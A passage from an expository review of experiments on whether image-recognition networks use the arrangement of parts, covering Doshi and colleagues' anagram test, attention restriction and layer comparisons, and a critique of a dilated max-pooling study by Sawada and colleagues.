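Random guessing among nine categories would score 1/81, or 1.2%. A network that only added up evidence from the separate squares would score zero, because it would give both images the same answer. Unlike the shape-bias ratio, this score can't rise just because a network has become worse at recognising texture.

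Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, including these:

| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Convolutional | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Convolutional | 55.1% | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Convolutional | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | about 76% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | Transformer | 76.4% | 23.6% |
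| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | Transformer | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with text | Transformer | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The highest-scoring networks were all vision transformers trained either without labels or on images paired with text. Their scores were close to those of people who saw each image for three quarters of a second. A transformer architecture is not enough for a high score, since ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP network have the same basic architecture and similar ImageNet accuracy, but their configural scores differ by 54 points.

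Two squares placed side by side can form a new local pattern, such as the tip of an ear, and a network might recognise the animal from that. The BagNets served as a control for this. They are well suited to using such patterns, yet they scored close to chance, so small patterns at the seams can't explain the high scores.

The results are less conclusive for ResNet-50. Each square is 64 pixels wide, so a head that spans two squares is much larger than the patches a BagNet processes, but it is still only part of the animal. ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs, while the 33-pixel BagNet solved four. This difference suggests that ResNet-50 makes some use of arrangement, but perhaps only over the intermediate distances that Farahat and colleagues describe.

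### What the anagrams say about shape bias

The configural score also helps test whether networks with a high shape bias use global shape. Doshi and colleagues found that networks trained on stylized images had a much higher shape bias than ordinary networks but about the same configural scores. They found the same for networks trained to resist adversarial changes and for networks that keep only their strongest activations, a method from Li and colleagues. These methods seem to make networks rely more on contours and parts, but little or no more on how those parts are arranged.

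Across all 86 networks, shape bias and the configural score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. When Doshi and colleagues removed the conflicting texture from the background of the cue-conflict images, the shape bias of ordinary networks rose about as much as it did with stylized training, although the networks hadn't changed.

A low configural score is harder to interpret than a high one. The anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background, and a network trained on ImageNet photographs may fail to recognise a painted wolf for reasons unrelated to arrangement. Larger and more varied training collections probably contain more paintings. Testing ResNet-50 on paintings in the same style, but made without the anagram constraint, would show how much of its low score comes from the style.

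### Restricting long-range interactions

Doshi and colleagues then looked inside some of the networks. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches, which exchange information only through a mechanism called attention. An extra set of activations, the class token, collects the information for the final answer. The researchers could therefore test the role of distance between patches by blocking attention between some of them.

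They restricted attention between patches in two transformers, DINOv2-B/14 and the ViT-B/16 trained on labels. Each patch could receive information only from patches up to one or two steps away in one condition, and only from patches further away in the other. They applied the restriction at different depths and left the class token's own attention unrestricted.

In DINOv2, limiting attention in the middle layers to nearby patches substantially changed the class token and sharply lowered the configural score, while limiting it to distant patches had little or no effect. ViT-B/16, which has a much lower configural score, depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues conclude that long-range interactions in the middle layers are crucial for recognising the anagrams.

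The two conditions also differ, however, in how much exchange between patches they block. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches. Away from the edges, only 13 of them lie within two steps of a given patch, counting the patch itself. The "nearby" condition therefore blocks about 95% of the possible exchanges and the "distant" condition only about 5%. A fairer comparison would let each patch receive information from 13 nearby patches in one condition and 13 distant ones in the other.

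"Long-range" is also relative here. Each DINOv2 patch is 14 pixels wide, so a patch three steps away can still belong to the same 64-pixel square of the anagram. The experiment is good evidence that DINOv2 needs information from beyond a patch's immediate neighbours, but it doesn't isolate the effect of how the squares are arranged. It also can't be applied directly to ResNet-50, which has no attention.

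### Comparing representations across layers

Another analysis works for both kinds of network. Doshi and colleagues compared the activations for three kinds of image pair, with 60 pairs of each:

- the same squares forming different animals, such as an anagram of a wolf and an elephant
- different squares forming different animals
- different squares forming the same animal

The test compares two images' activations in each layer using the cosine of the angle between them. The anagram pairs should be the most similar if the activations mainly reflect the separate pieces, while the pairs showing the same animal should be the most similar if the activations mainly reflect the animal.

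In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, a transformer with a configural score of 77.8%, the anagram pairs were the most similar. Pairs showing the same animal began to grow more similar just past the middle layers, and later became more similar than the anagram pairs. By the last layers, sharing the same squares had no effect on similarity. In ResNet-50, the anagram pairs were the most similar in every layer, and showing the same animal had only a slight effect at the end.

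Across all the networks, those with higher configural scores had final activations that depended more on the animal (a correlation of 0.80) and less on the squares (−0.70). The first correlation is partly expected, because a network that names the animals correctly must usually have activations that distinguish them.

The ResNet-50 result indicates which signal is stronger, but it doesn't show that the network lacks information about the arrangement. Cosine similarity mostly reflects the largest differences in activation, so a strong response to the pieces could hide a weak arrangement signal. Researchers could look for that weaker signal by training a probe to distinguish the two orders of the same squares and testing it on new anagrams.

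### Widening the pooling window

If convolutional networks combine information over too short a distance, changing how they pool activations might help. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) tried this with ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50. The network's max pooling normally takes the largest of nine neighbouring activations in a 3 × 3 window. A dilation of 2 spaces the nine activations two positions apart, so the window spans 5 × 5 positions.

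Sawada and colleagues left the convolutional weights unchanged and retrained only the final classifier on each of six small datasets. For comparison, they tested a network from an earlier paper by Iwata and Okuda, who had trained it on ImageNet with a dilation of 3 in all its 3 × 3 convolutions. They also scored each dataset by smoothing away fine detail and measuring how similar the images remained to the originals. A score near 1 means the images contain little fine texture.

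| Dataset | Similarity after smoothing | Standard network | Dilated max pooling | Dilated convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.999 | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 0.989 | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 0.821 | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 0.810 | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 0.709 | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 0.699 | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

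Dilated pooling improved accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on four. The gain on silhouettes was about seven images out of 1,400. Sawada and colleagues recommend the method for datasets with a similarity score above 0.8, but it helped on only two of the four datasets above that score. Dilated convolutions improved accuracy on all four of those, though that network was trained with the dilation in place.

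Sawada and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift towards shape at the expense of texture, but the network's design suggests a simpler explanation for much of it. ResNeXt-50 has only one max pooling layer, near the input, and dilating it widens the receptive field there from 11 to 15 pixels. Receptive fields in later layers grow by the same four pixels, but many of them already cover most or all of the image.

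The change also discards detail. In the standard design, the pooling window moves two positions at a time. If it also reads only every second position, it skips three quarters of the activations in the layer below, because it always lands on the same alternate rows and columns. This loss could easily make dog breeds harder to tell apart, even if the network made no more use of overall form. Sawada and colleagues didn't test the altered network on cue-conflict images or rearranged parts, so we can't tell from the accuracies whether it used shape more or just lost fine detail.
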